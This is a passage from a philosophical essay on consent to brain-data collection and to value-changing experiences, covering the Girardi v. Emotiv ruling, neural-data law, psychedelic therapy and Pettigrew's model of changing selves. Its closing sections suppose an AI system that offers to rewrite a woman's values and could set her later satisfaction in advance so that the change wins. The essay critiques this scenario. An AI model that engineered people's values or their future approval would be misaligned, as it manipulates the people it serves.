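Training a model is also a further use, but it raises problems of its own. A brain foundation model is an AI system trained on recordings from many people, which developers can adapt to various tasks. Such a model might learn to recognize the patterns that accompany seizures, so there are good reasons to build one. It might also contain almost nothing recognizable as Ana's, in which case privacy gives her only a weak objection. Her stronger objection is that she can't effectively withdraw her consent after the model is trained. The company can delete her recordings,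 but Bradbury notes that removing their influence from a trained model is extremely difficult. *The Nuremberg Code* lets a subject leave an experiment, but Ana could only stop contributing to later models.

Ana might also object to what the model is for, and removing her name from the data wouldn't address that objection. If she thinks employers shouldn't monitor their workers' attention, she has a reason to refuse to help build software that would let them do it, even if the software never reveals anything about her.

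After *Science* asked about the training, Interaxon's chief marketing officer agreed that the company should tell its users explicitly. The company now states in its privacy policy that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data. This improves disclosure, but a customer can read the statement without authorizing anything. Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, also told *Science* that it was using customers' recordings to develop a model of the brain. Mediafax reports that Emotiv then changed its policy to require users' consent for this use, which comes closer to what Faden and Beauchamp mean by authorization. A Chinese company, MATRIX, is developing a platform on which people could charge for access to their sleep data. Payment would at least make the request obvious, although someone short of money might find it hard to refuse.

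### Girardi v. Emotiv

In August 2023, the Supreme Court of Chile became the first court to rule that a consumer neurotechnology company, Emotiv, had violated a person's constitutional rights by failing to protect his brain data. The case concerned the difference between recording someone's brain and using the recording for something else. José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting the plaintiff, recounts the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026).

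The plaintiff, Guido Girardi, was a physician and former senator who had bought the Insight, a wireless Emotiv headset. He chose the free licence, which didn't let him access his own recordings, because Emotiv offered that only to customers who bought a "Pro" licence. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after a customer deleted the account. Girardi had also accepted a privacy policy that let Emotiv keep his data and share them with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved.

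Although he had consented on paper, the court found that Emotiv had violated his rights by collecting and keeping his brain data for research without his explicit consent, even in anonymized form, according to a survey of neurorights law on the site Mindomo. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Context describes this as the first order to delete illegally collected brain data. The court also directed Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the sale and use of the device.

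Under the ruling, research needs separate consent. A customer who accepts general terms to use a headset has not agreed to take part in research, and the company can't make up for the missing consent by removing his name. The licence terms also suggest that Girardi may not have understood what he was sharing, because he could not look at the recordings to check what they contained before others used them.

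Courts elsewhere may not follow the ruling. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* points out that the case depended on a constitutional protection of mental integrity that Chile added in 2021 and that most jurisdictions lack. The court dealt with data in a cloud account, which a company can delete, but an order to delete recordings is a weaker remedy if the company has already trained a model on them.

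### What the companies' policies allow

Girardi's terms were not unusual. The Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection of the brain, reviewed the user agreements and privacy policies of 30 companies selling neurotechnology to consumers. Only one company meaningfully restricted how it could use customers' data or whether it could sell that data (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024, *Safeguarding Brain Data*). According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, nearly all the companies had complete control over the data users provided.

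*Science* reviewed a larger group of 57 companies for its 2026 investigation. Four had no privacy policy and another 11 had one that covered only visitors to their websites, so about a quarter of the companies had no published terms for the brain data their devices collect. Only six explicitly promised not to sell users' brain data, and more than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a new owner if another company bought them.

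These counts don't show whether policies have become better or worse since 2024, because the two reviews covered different numbers of companies and reported different things. They also describe what companies have reserved the right to do, so a policy that allows sales doesn't prove that the company has sold anything. But a customer deciding whether to agree has only the policy to rely on, and she couldn't learn from most of these policies who might eventually receive her recordings.

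### The law on neural data

The broadest international statement is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted on 11 November 2025. It covers neural data, such as EEG, and other data that could be used to infer a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance. It would therefore apply to an employer who estimated a worker's stress from her pulse without recording her brain activity.

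Under the Recommendation, states should protect both kinds of data, for instance by requiring an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares them, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. A state could therefore authorize some collection by law without asking the person. The rules are stricter for workplaces, where workers must opt in individually, with free and informed consent, and be able to opt out at any time. An employer may not share a worker's data outside the business without the worker's explicit prior approval. Healthy children should not use neurotechnology merely to improve their performance.

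Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) explains that the Recommendation sets a shared standard and encourages states to reform their own laws, but imposes no enforceable prohibitions. It also warns that unequal power at work and in commerce may undermine meaningful consent, and that rules built on consent may therefore protect people too little. For example, a worker whose manager offers her a fatigue-monitoring headband may doubt that she can safely refuse, even with a written assurance that she can.

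In the United States, the rules depend on where a person lives. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana had enacted laws on neural data by mid-2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (2025). All four amended existing privacy laws, but they define neural data differently. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), some definitions include only signals from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Others also include the peripheral nervous system, which connects the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. A wristband that picks up electrical activity in the muscles could therefore collect neural data under one state's law but not another's. Consumer contracts rarely use the term "neural data", so a customer may not be able to tell from her contract which rules apply.

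Colorado's definition of neural data covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems, but the law places neural data within a larger category of "biological data", which it protects only when someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could significantly narrow the law's scope. If a company estimated Ana's mood from her EEG but did not intend to use the data to identify her, the law might not apply, even though the company had learned something she would rather keep private. Montana's law is the only one of the four that explicitly covers data captured by neurotechnologies and excludes nonneural information, though the others may do so implicitly. A law on neural data might therefore not cover an estimate of Ana's mood based on her pulse, although the UNESCO Recommendation would.

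Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that these laws, where they apply, often require separate, informed consent for each purpose and each third party. That would let Ana agree to a sleep report but refuse research, or accept one research partner and refuse another. By February 2026, legislators had proposed seven more bills in Alabama, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont. All seven treat neural data as highly sensitive and rely on consent, but they vary in scope.

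At the federal level, medical privacy law and the Food and Drug Administration cover medical uses. The Record found no equivalent for other uses, and so nothing to stop a company from building a database of brain data from millions of consumers. According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, a federal bill called the MIND Act would require the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, to set up a commission to report on gaps in existing law, good practice for companies, and any further powers the agency needs. As described, the bill would not itself give Ana a right to refuse anything.

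The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives stronger protection to biometric and health data, and brain signals might qualify as either. But according to Open Forum, headsets sold for wellness rather than as medical devices often fall into gaps between health, consumer and privacy law.

### What companies and a citizens' jury think

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on the governance of neural data in October 2026. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sorted their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, "inferred data" (which might include an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions), and supporting material such as information about the device.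 Because the firms already distinguish a recording from what they learn from it, it is harder to argue that asking for separate consent to each would be impractical.

The OECD's analysts favour rules that depend on the context, purpose and risk of each application, rather than one rule for every firm, because firms collect and use neural data in such different ways. They also recommend clarifying how the law classifies neural data and who is responsible for the data as they pass between companies. Jared Genser, who co-wrote the Neurorights Foundation's review, noticed that the 16 firms in the OECD paper reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported dealing with a data protection authority. Sixteen firms are too few to represent an industry, but this would help to explain why safety testing might receive more attention than what happens to the recordings.

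The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, commissioned a citizens' jury to learn what the public expects. In March 2026, 20 people met online three times over two weeks to watch videos by specialists, hear from experts and discuss how to get the benefits of neurotechnology while managing the risks. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* summarizes the ICO's July report on the jury. The jurors supported devices that help people manage pain or that detect tiredness in drivers. They strongly opposed using brain data to monitor how well employees or students concentrate. They worried about discrimination against people whose brains differ from a supposed norm, and about how hard it would be to refuse a boss or a teacher.

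The jurors' top two priorities for trustworthy neurotechnology were choice and control, according to another account on Mondaq. They found ordinary terms and conditions too complex to secure informed consent, and they wanted companies to explain both the main use and any later uses before asking people to opt in. One juror suggested letting people decide about consent retroactively. As software improves, this could help if companies had to ask again before looking for something new in an old recording. It would work only if the company had kept a way to contact the person, which is harder once it has removed names and email addresses.

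The jurors also thought that design rules, such as keeping recordings on the person's own device, were more realistic protection than expecting each user to work through a consent form. That seems right for sleep tracking. If Ana's headband produced her sleep report without sending her brain data to the company, she would have far fewer permissions to consider. The jury's views are qualitative, and the ICO does not present them as those of the British public, but the jurors spent time on the subject, which few headband buyers will do. The ICO plans to consult on formal guidance in early 2027.

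### Separate rules for brain data, or rules about use

The jurors were surprised to learn that British law doesn't automatically give brain data the extra protection it gives other especially sensitive information. They wanted a new legal category for brain data because it can capture subconscious thoughts and intentions that people can't fully control. The United Nations special rapporteur on privacy also favoured special treatment in a panel discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*. Another speaker, the legal researcher Petra Zandonella, answered that the privacy rights in the European Convention on Human Rights are already broad enough.

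Muñoz objects to new categories for a different reason. In The Transmitter, he argues that the law should regulate brain data according to how people use them, not where they come from. He thinks this would protect the people who provide the data without halting basic research. A neuroscientist studying vision and a company estimating its customers' moods might hold very similar recordings but pose different risks. Rules based on the source of the data would burden both, and a laboratory that shares recordings across state lines must also handle several definitions of brain data.

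A category based on where data comes from can also be too narrow. Colarocco, in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, points out that companies can build a detailed psychological profile from someone's social media behaviour, without any biometric data. If such a profile shows that Ana is lonely and easily persuaded at two in the morning, she has much the same reason to object as she would if it had come from her EEG. Levy's parity principle would lead one to expect such cases. A rule against exploiting her loneliness would cover both the profile and the EEG.

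Rules about use have a weakness too, since they may apply too late. A company might collect recordings for an acceptable purpose and keep them until some other use becomes possible or profitable. By then the customer may have forgotten that the recordings exist, and she can't change her brain the way she could change a stolen password. A special category can require the company to ask before it collects anything and to limit how long it keeps the recordings, without anyone having to predict what software will be able to infer from them in ten years.

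Girardi's case offers some support to both sides. His complaint was largely about use, because Emotiv's policy let it keep his data and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. But he won under a constitutional protection that Chile had adopted specifically for the brain. A legislator can combine the two approaches, since they apply at different stages. Extra protection for neural data makes most sense when the data are recorded and stored, because the person can't tell at that stage what she is giving away. Rules about inference and further use should apply whatever the source of the data, since it matters little to Ana whether her insurer learned of her depression from a headband or from her search history. Research could then have its own conditions, such as specific consent and limits on sharing, without being subject to every rule written for advertisers.

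### Devices that read and adjust the brain

So far Ana's headband has only recorded her. Some devices also act on the brain. UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) describes brain-computer interfaces that can translate the brain's signals and send signals back. In a closed loop, the device records activity, adjusts its stimulation in response, then records the effect to choose the next adjustment. The ICO's jurors were comfortable with lower barriers for consumer devices that only record, but wanted much stricter standards, including medical-grade testing, for those that can also send signals to the brain. In its Recommendation, UNESCO also asks states to address the ethical questions that closed loops raise.

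In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed systems that combine AI with neurotechnology. Its statement, *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), describes how these systems could infer hidden mental states, tailor their influence to each person and shape thinking through continuous feedback. The group acknowledges that many of these abilities remain unevenly developed. It argues that the systems raise a different problem from protecting individuals' data, because the devices, models, cloud services and business practices work together as an infrastructure. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's recommendations, which include stronger protection under European law for neural data and inferences from them, and a review of whether existing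 rules are adequate for these systems.

A single act of consent covers very little of what a closed loop does. Suppose Ana's headband checked her brain once a second and could respond each time with a faint current. Over eight hours of sleep, it would have 28,800 chances to adjust her brain. She can't approve each adjustment, so she can authorize only a goal and some limits. That may be enough if the goal is deeper sleep and the limits are tight, just as a patient can agree to a course of treatment without approving every dose.

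A doctor can usually describe a course of treatment in advance. But a closed-loop device sets each step based on the person's response to the last one, so neither Ana nor the company may know at the start what it will end up doing. If its goal were to keep her calm during the day, and she was calmest when she wasn't thinking about her old job, it might come to damp those thoughts whenever they began. Even if each adjustment were small, within a few months she might think about work much less often, having agreed only to feel calmer.

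The company could ask for her consent again every month and show her a record of what the device had changed. Both would help if the device had affected only her sleep. If it had also weakened her interest in working, the record might show her a loss that she no longer minded, and her renewed consent would be partly a product of the device.

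## Consenting to a change that cannot be imagined beforehand

The makers of sleep headbands could tell their customers far more than they do. But even full disclosure would leave some ignorance, because people can learn what certain experiences are like only by having them. If consent requires understanding, it isn't obvious that anyone can consent to such an experience.

### The chance to become a vampire

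The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem famous. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), you get one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would make you immortal, strong and elegant. You would also have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern vampires use the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have accepted. They say they would never go back but can't explain why to a human.

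You would probably like to decide by comparing your present life with life as a vampire. Paul argues that you can't do this rationally. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of the book, sets out her reasoning, which comes to this:

1. To choose rationally, you estimate how good each possible outcome would be, weigh it by how likely it is, and take the option that does best overall.
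2. In a personal choice like this one, how good an outcome would be depends on what it would be like to live it. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. You work out what a future would be like by imagining yourself in it, and you can do that only with experiences you have already had.
4. Being a vampire is unlike anything you have experienced.
5. So you can't estimate its subjective value, and you can't choose rationally in the usual way.

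Paul's smaller example, about breakfast in Thailand, shows how this problem differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you rate ripe pineapple at 6 and unripe pineapple at 1, and there is a 70 percent chance that the hotel's pineapple is ripe. Its expected value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, which you can compare with the value of toast. The menu also offers durian, which some people call the king of fruits and others compare to kissing a dead rat. If you have never eaten durian, you have no value to use in this calculation, even if you are certain it is ripe.

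Eating durian is only epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or your priorities. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both, as becoming a vampire would and as she thinks having a first child does. The personal half raises the question of whether your values before or after the change should decide. But the epistemic half is a problem by itself, even for someone whose values wouldn't change.

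Paul allows for other ways of choosing. You could refuse, for example, because you think vampires are immoral. You could also go by impersonal facts about how people in general respond, but she thinks this leaves out what the life would be like for you, which is what you most wanted to consider. She suggests asking whether you want to discover what it is like to be a vampire, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant, since you can answer that now. Bykvist replies that many normal people, himself included, don't care about such discoveries. A doctor couldn't count on patients caring either, since someone who goes to a clinic with depression wants to feel better and may have no curiosity about unknown states of mind.

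### Estimating without imagining

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that you have to imagine an outcome before you can estimate its value. Bykvist points out that if an experience is good for you because you like it, you only need to know whether you will like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe. It would be rational to look, even with no idea what you would see.

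Few real experiences please everyone, and Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, explains how the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accounts for this. Pettigrew treats the value of an outcome as another uncertainty, and uses testimony and statistics to estimate how likely each value is. Suppose 60 percent of first-time tasters rate durian at 8 and the other 40 percent rate it at −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−5), or 2.8. If pineapple has a value of 4.5, it is the better choice, and you can work that out without knowing how durian tastes.

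The ratings can be hard to get. To measure how much someone values an outcome, Pettigrew asks which gambles she would accept in its place. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If she values a certain trip to Italy as much as a 75 percent chance of the best outcome and a 25 percent chance of the worst, the trip is worth 7.5. Randell objects that this treats risk as having no value of its own. Mountaineers would enjoy the same climb less if it were safe, and a person drawn to an unknown experience may likewise value the risk.

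A more practical difficulty is that you may not resemble the people who supplied the figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an argument from Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural say so. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her own chance is a half. If the experience were more unfamiliar, she might not even know which of her traits would put her in such a subgroup.

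Paul also worries that relying on statistics means giving up one's autonomy. She imagines Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the data suggest she would be better off childless. Bykvist sees nothing wrong with this, because if Sally wants a child in order to be happy, she is using evidence to get what she wants. That seems right, and patients do much the same when they ask about success rates. Paul concedes in the book's afterword that knowing some features of an experience may be enough to judge it. Someone who has gone without sleep and been devoted to a vulnerable person already knows part of what parenthood is like.

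A person can rationally choose a change she cannot imagine if she has decent evidence of how people like her have fared after it. Doctors offering psychedelic therapy now face the practical question of whether patients have such evidence.

### Lasting changes after psychedelics

In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as LSD or psilocybin, which comes from "magic" mushrooms, as part of psychotherapy. Many patients report that the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, and that words can't convey what it was like. The experience lasts a few hours, but it can also leave patients changed in ways that have little to do with their illness.

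Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, reviews evidence that the treatment can change people. Several studies found that people were more open, in the psychological sense of being curious and attentive to feelings and beauty, for weeks or months afterwards. Some patients revised their priorities or took up new habits, and one follow-up found lasting changes 4.5 years after treatment. In another study, smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and seven failed attempts to quit were given psilocybin. Those who succeeded often said that quitting was one of the least important effects.

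In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 percent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 percent said they had changed for the worse, so most reported no change in their values. For relationships with other people, the figures were 25 percent and 7 percent.

Jacobs calls these findings preliminary. He argues that recovery from a serious illness wouldn't explain why one patient became a vegetarian and remained one, and that some smokers reported other changes without managing to quit. But the size of the effects varies between research centres, and the studies are small. *Psilocybin-Induced Mystical-Type Experiences are Related to Persisting Positive Effects*, a Danish study, drew on 35 sessions. Participants can also usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so a placebo comparison does little to separate the drug's effects from the effects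 of expecting to be changed. A doctor can honestly tell a patient that her values may change, but not how likely this is for her.

### Enhanced consent

Smith and Sisti (2021), in *Ethics and ego dissolution*, propose telling patients more than doctors usually do about psychiatric drugs. Under their "enhanced consent", patients would hear that they may feel they have lost themselves, or that everything is connected. They would also hear that they may become more outgoing or more spiritual, even if they aren't spiritual now, and that the benefits may depend on such changes. The disclosure also covers rare risks to mental health and the possibility that a therapist will touch them. The suggested wording about communicating with higher powers or deeper realities includes the statement "we cannot tell you exactly what this is like".

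Smith and Sisti think such a patient can consent, since people get married, change jobs and start psychotherapy without being able to imagine fully what will follow. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, finds these comparisons inadequate. A relationship or a course of psychotherapy changes someone gradually, so she can reconsider at each stage, and she can leave a job she dislikes. A single psychedelic session may change her in ways that are hard to reverse, and her earlier experiences give her far fewer clues to what it will be like.

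A patient also can't easily reconsider during a psychedelic therapy session. Villiger, in *How to Make Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy Safer*, argues that psychedelics weaken a patient's decision-making capacity, control and resistance to outside influence. The freedom to stop that *The Nuremberg Code* gives experimental subjects is less useful to someone in that state. She therefore has to decide beforehand whether a therapist may, for example, hold her hand if she panics, although she can't yet picture the situation.

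Jacobs thinks enhanced consent achieves one of the two purposes of informed consent. It can stop doctors from treating people without permission, because a well-prepared patient knows enough to authorize the treatment. He compares her to a gambler who pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, hoping to win an unknown prize. The gamble is unwise, but it is the gambler's own choice. Consent is also meant to help a patient choose what suits her values, which requires her to understand the facts that matter to her decision, such as a risk of infertility but not the gauge of a needle. These facts include what a psychedelic experience is like and how it might change her, which Jacobs thinks she can't grasp in advance.

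He concludes that informed consent, as doctors usually understand it, is impossible for this treatment, so nobody can require it. He would still insist on the patient's permission and on honesty about the treatment. A clinic should tell her that this may be one of the most meaningful experiences of her life, that it leaves some people worse off, and that the illness she came with may later seem minor. He would also give her decision another name, such as "reflective commitment".

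This dispute is partly about the definition of informed consent. Jacobs accepts that well-prepared patients understand enough to authorize the treatment, so by Faden and Beauchamp's definition they may well have given informed consent. But he points out that better consent forms can't give a patient the chance to check the experience against her values before she has it.

Jacobs's claim that nobody can require the impossible needs more defence, because a clinic that can't obtain informed consent could instead decline to offer the treatment. He points out that doctors treat people without informed consent in emergencies, but most people considering psychedelic therapy can wait, unlike an unconscious patient. He answers the charge that he is exempting psychedelics from the normal rules by arguing that the same problem arises for any transformative treatment. Jacobs (2025) returns to this charge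 and distinguishes accommodating an unusual treatment from excusing it from scrutiny.

### Consenting in order to escape

Villiger argues that many patients can give informed consent even by Jacobs's demanding standard. A severely depressed woman can't imagine the psychedelic session, but she knows from experience what her depression is like and that she wants it to end.

The structure of his argument comes from Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. She simplifies the decision to four outcomes, in which a person transitions or doesn't and is then happy or unhappy. Many trans people know from experience that they will not be happy without transitioning, which rules out one of the four. Their choice is then between near-certain unhappiness and an unknown chance of happiness, so they can choose to transition without knowing what life afterward will be like.

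A depressed patient also needs some assurance that the treatment won't make things worse, so Villiger looks for evidence of how likely she is to improve or get worse, and by how much in each case. In one meta-analysis, 57 percent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 percent went into remission. Negative symptoms followed the sessions in 0.9 percent of participants both at Johns Hopkins University, which had 250, and at a Swiss laboratory, which had 110. That comes to about three people in total. Reviews found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drugs. The patient can use this evidence in place of imagination. She can also understand the purpose of the transformation, because on Villiger's account it is how the therapy works, and the patient wants her outlook to change.

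This is a good answer to the epistemic problem, but the figures don't quite support it. They measure symptoms, but Jacobs worries about unwelcome changes to people's values and relationships, which 5 to 7 percent of participants reported in the early pooled analysis. A patient who hears only the 0.9 percent figure may badly underestimate the chance of a change she would regret. People who are already very ill also risk getting worse. In one trial for treatment-resistant depression, three participants showed suicidal behaviour, and Jacobs suggests that disappointment in a much-advertised cure might contribute to hopelessness.

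Villiger acknowledges that his figures come from small trials with a great deal of support, which excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. When he wrote in early 2024, researchers had published only two phase 2 trials, the mid-sized studies that precede large ones. He would let clinics relax the conditions only gradually, and stop if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

Jacobs's argument also assumes that the patient needs a transformation to escape depression. That may be true of someone who has tried everything else. But when he wrote, the only published trial to compare psilocybin therapy directly with a standard antidepressant had found no significant difference in their effects on depression. A patient who hasn't tried a standard antidepressant has another option, with less unknown about it, and her doctor should tell her so.

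Villiger has since made the broader claim that consent can remain valid even when a person's ignorance cannot be reduced. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss this claim in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*. The claim would matter most for people who are not in an unbearable state.

### Testimony from people who have already changed

Some clinicians suggest that prospective patients talk to former ones. According to Villiger, a former patient can explain how the strange parts of the experience were connected with getting better, and can tell a newcomer that the sense of being a separate self may dissolve. The newcomer still won't be able to imagine this, but if it happens she will recognize it and be less alarmed.

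Former patients have a harder time conveying what the experience was like. In *This is you teaching you*, a study of therapists who use ketamine, one therapist reported understanding clients' accounts far more easily after trying the drug. This fits Paul's view that description leaves something out, but it is weak evidence, because all the therapists thought personal experience deepened their understanding of clients, including at least one who had no such experience and so had little basis for judging.

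Testimony can also mislead about how often people change. The survey behind *Learning from boundlessness* asked people how their understanding had altered as part of their "transformation". Their answers may show what transformation involves, but people who took psychedelics and noticed little change would have had little to report. A clinic introduces the same bias if it puts a patient in touch only with enthusiasts. Enthusiasts also judge the result by the preferences they have now, as the vampires do.

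The listener's expectations are also a problem. *Ethical Issues and Recommendations in Psychedelic Research and Practice*, a review that found sixteen articles on consent, reports that some authors doubt whether patients can be fully informed, because media hype has given them unrealistic hopes. Villiger notes that psychedelics may also amplify a person's expectations, so a glowing account might help to produce the experience it describes. The account would then be a poor predictor of what someone who hadn't heard it would experience. A clinic could reduce these distortions by letting patients also hear from people who felt no different afterwards and people who regret taking part.

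### A person who is already well

Villiger's argument doesn't work for a person who has nothing to escape from. He contrasts the depressed patient with Paul's example of a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist is content, so he has no present misery to settle the choice. His music draws on his trained hearing and his life as a blind man, and a new sense might enrich that life or undermine it.

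Some invented numbers show how much the decision can depend on a person's starting condition. Suppose a treatment has a 50 percent chance of helping and a 10 percent chance of doing serious harm. A patient whose life stands at 1 on a ten-point scale would rise to 6 or fall to 0. Her expected change is 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 1, a gain of 2.4. A healthy person at 7 would rise to 8 or fall to 0, so his expected change is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 7, a loss of 0.2. If the chance of harm were 2 percent, he would gain 0.36 and should accept. The patient should accept in either case, so even a large error about the risk wouldn't change her decision. The healthy man's decision depends on the chance of harm, which is the hardest thing to estimate for an unfamiliar experience.

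Smokers are a borderline case. Villiger doubts that most of them find their present state bad enough for his argument, and he thinks they should try more predictable treatments first. He cites the smokers who ranked quitting among the least important effects of psilocybin after taking it, and infers that smoking hadn't troubled them much. But the treatment may have changed what seemed important to them. People who have failed to quit seven times and then volunteer for an experimental drug trial presumably cared about quitting beforehand.

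Some writers would also offer psychedelics to people who have no illness but want to become morally better. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* considers the drugs as a voluntary aid to moral self-improvement, alongside practices such as psychotherapy or spiritual observance, and argues that a person who uses them this way can still engage critically with reasons. Such a person could still want to discover what she might become, as Paul suggests. But a clinic couldn't justify the risk by saying that her present condition was intolerable, so it would need much better evidence about unwelcome changes than it needs for severely depressed patients.

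Ana falls between these cases. She isn't ill, but she knows what her resentment is like and wants to be rid of it. She also knows what it is to be content, so she might not find it very hard to imagine having only the resentment removed. If the system would also remove her wish for a working life, she is more like the saxophonist, because she would risk something she values. She could instead hire a carer for three days a week, or get her brother to help, and see whether she still minded looking after her father. Nobody has accepted the system's offer before, so she has no former patients to ask and no figures for the risks, and the system may have none either.

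## Whether the earlier or the later self should decide

Suppose the AI system had made its offer before and could introduce Ana to a thousand people who had accepted it. All of them used to resent looking after a parent, and all are now content and would accept again. Their testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure changed what they care about, and they judge it by the values it gave them. If the system had made them care only about polishing spoons, they might be just as grateful, as long as they could keep doing it.

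The approval problem is that a change of values can make a person glad of the change, so her gladness is weak evidence that it was good for her. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Ana thinks a knee operation is as likely to harm a patient as to help him. If 90 percent of the patients it helps are later glad of it, and so are 20 percent of those it harms, then meeting one glad patient should raise her confidence that it helped him from 50 to about 82 percent. Now suppose a procedure produces gladness directly, so that 99 percent of the people it helps are glad, and so are 97 percent of those it harms. If Ana again starts at 50 percent, meeting one glad person should raise her confidence only to about 50.5 percent. She would learn more from meeting someone who regrets the procedure, because regret occurs in spite of it, and this should make her 75 percent confident that it harmed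 him.

L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steered later judge it legitimate. Pettigrew explains in an article on their objection that this test often fails when the nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, since she may approve of the nudge only because of the change.

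It doesn't follow that the earlier self should always decide. Ana's present values also have causes she didn't choose, she has never tried the life she is being offered, and she may spend decades living with the result. If a man who was indifferent to having children comes to adore his daughter, it would be odd to dismiss his devotion because fatherhood produced it.

### Letting every self count

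*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes a way to take both selves into account. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, which a child would reduce, but he had watched some of those friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. He didn't know whether to go by his current values or the ones he might acquire.

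His answer is to treat a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group, like the chief executive of a company, until the next self takes over. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that the present self owes future selves some consideration because her decisions affect them. She may also owe something to past selves, if their sacrifices put her where she is now.

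His rule for making a decision works like this:

1. For each way things could turn out, ask how much each of the person's selves in that life would value it.
2. Give each self a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1. Multiply each self's score by her weight and add up the results.
3. Multiply that total by how likely the present self thinks the outcome is, and add up the products for all the outcomes an option could have.
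4. Choose the option with the highest sum.

The third step uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew thinks all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self relies on her best estimate, though they could if she relied only on her own values.

Under this rule, a future self scores only the life she actually gets. Pettigrew illustrates this with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Either way, you will prefer the ice cream, but you should obviously choose the first menu because you will love what you get.

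Pettigrew therefore rejects the common reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". One of his characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't exchange it for any other. But she would love the later child just as much, so her future love doesn't favour either option. So her present preference for a child without the risk decides the matter, and she should wait.

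We can apply the rule to the version of Ana's offer that would remove her wish for a working life. The scores are invented:

| | Present Ana's score | Later Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed life | 2 | 9 |
| Unchanged life | 5 | 5 |

Later Ana has the altered values in the top row and her present values in the bottom row. If present Ana's ratings have weight *w* and later Ana's have weight 1 − *w*, the changed life scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*. The unchanged life scores 5 whatever the weights, so the changed life scores higher if *w* is below 4/7 (about 0.57). With equal weights it scores 5.5, although present Ana thinks it much worse than the unchanged life.

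Counting a past self could reverse this result. Suppose a younger Ana gave up a great deal to train for her career, and would have scored the changed life 1 and the unchanged life 6. If she gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two selves get 0.4 each, the changed life scores 4.6 and the unchanged life 5.2.

Pettigrew suggests that a self's weight could depend on its sacrifices and on how much it shares the present self's memories, beliefs and values. But he admits that these considerations don't fix exact numbers. In the two-self version, Ana should accept if her own weight is 0.5 and refuse if it is 0.6, and it is hard to see how anyone could show which weight is right.

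### When another party designs the later self

The score of 9 creates a more serious difficulty, because the AI system could choose Ana's later satisfaction in advance. If she slowly got used to caring for her father, her satisfaction would depend on what that life was like. But suppose the system designed a later Ana who scored the changed life 100. That life would total 100 − 98*w*, and it would win if her present self's weight *w* was below 95/98, or about 0.97. To refuse, Ana would have to give her later self only about 3 percent of the weight. Even if she now scored the changed life 0, it would win unless her present self had at least 95 percent of the weight.

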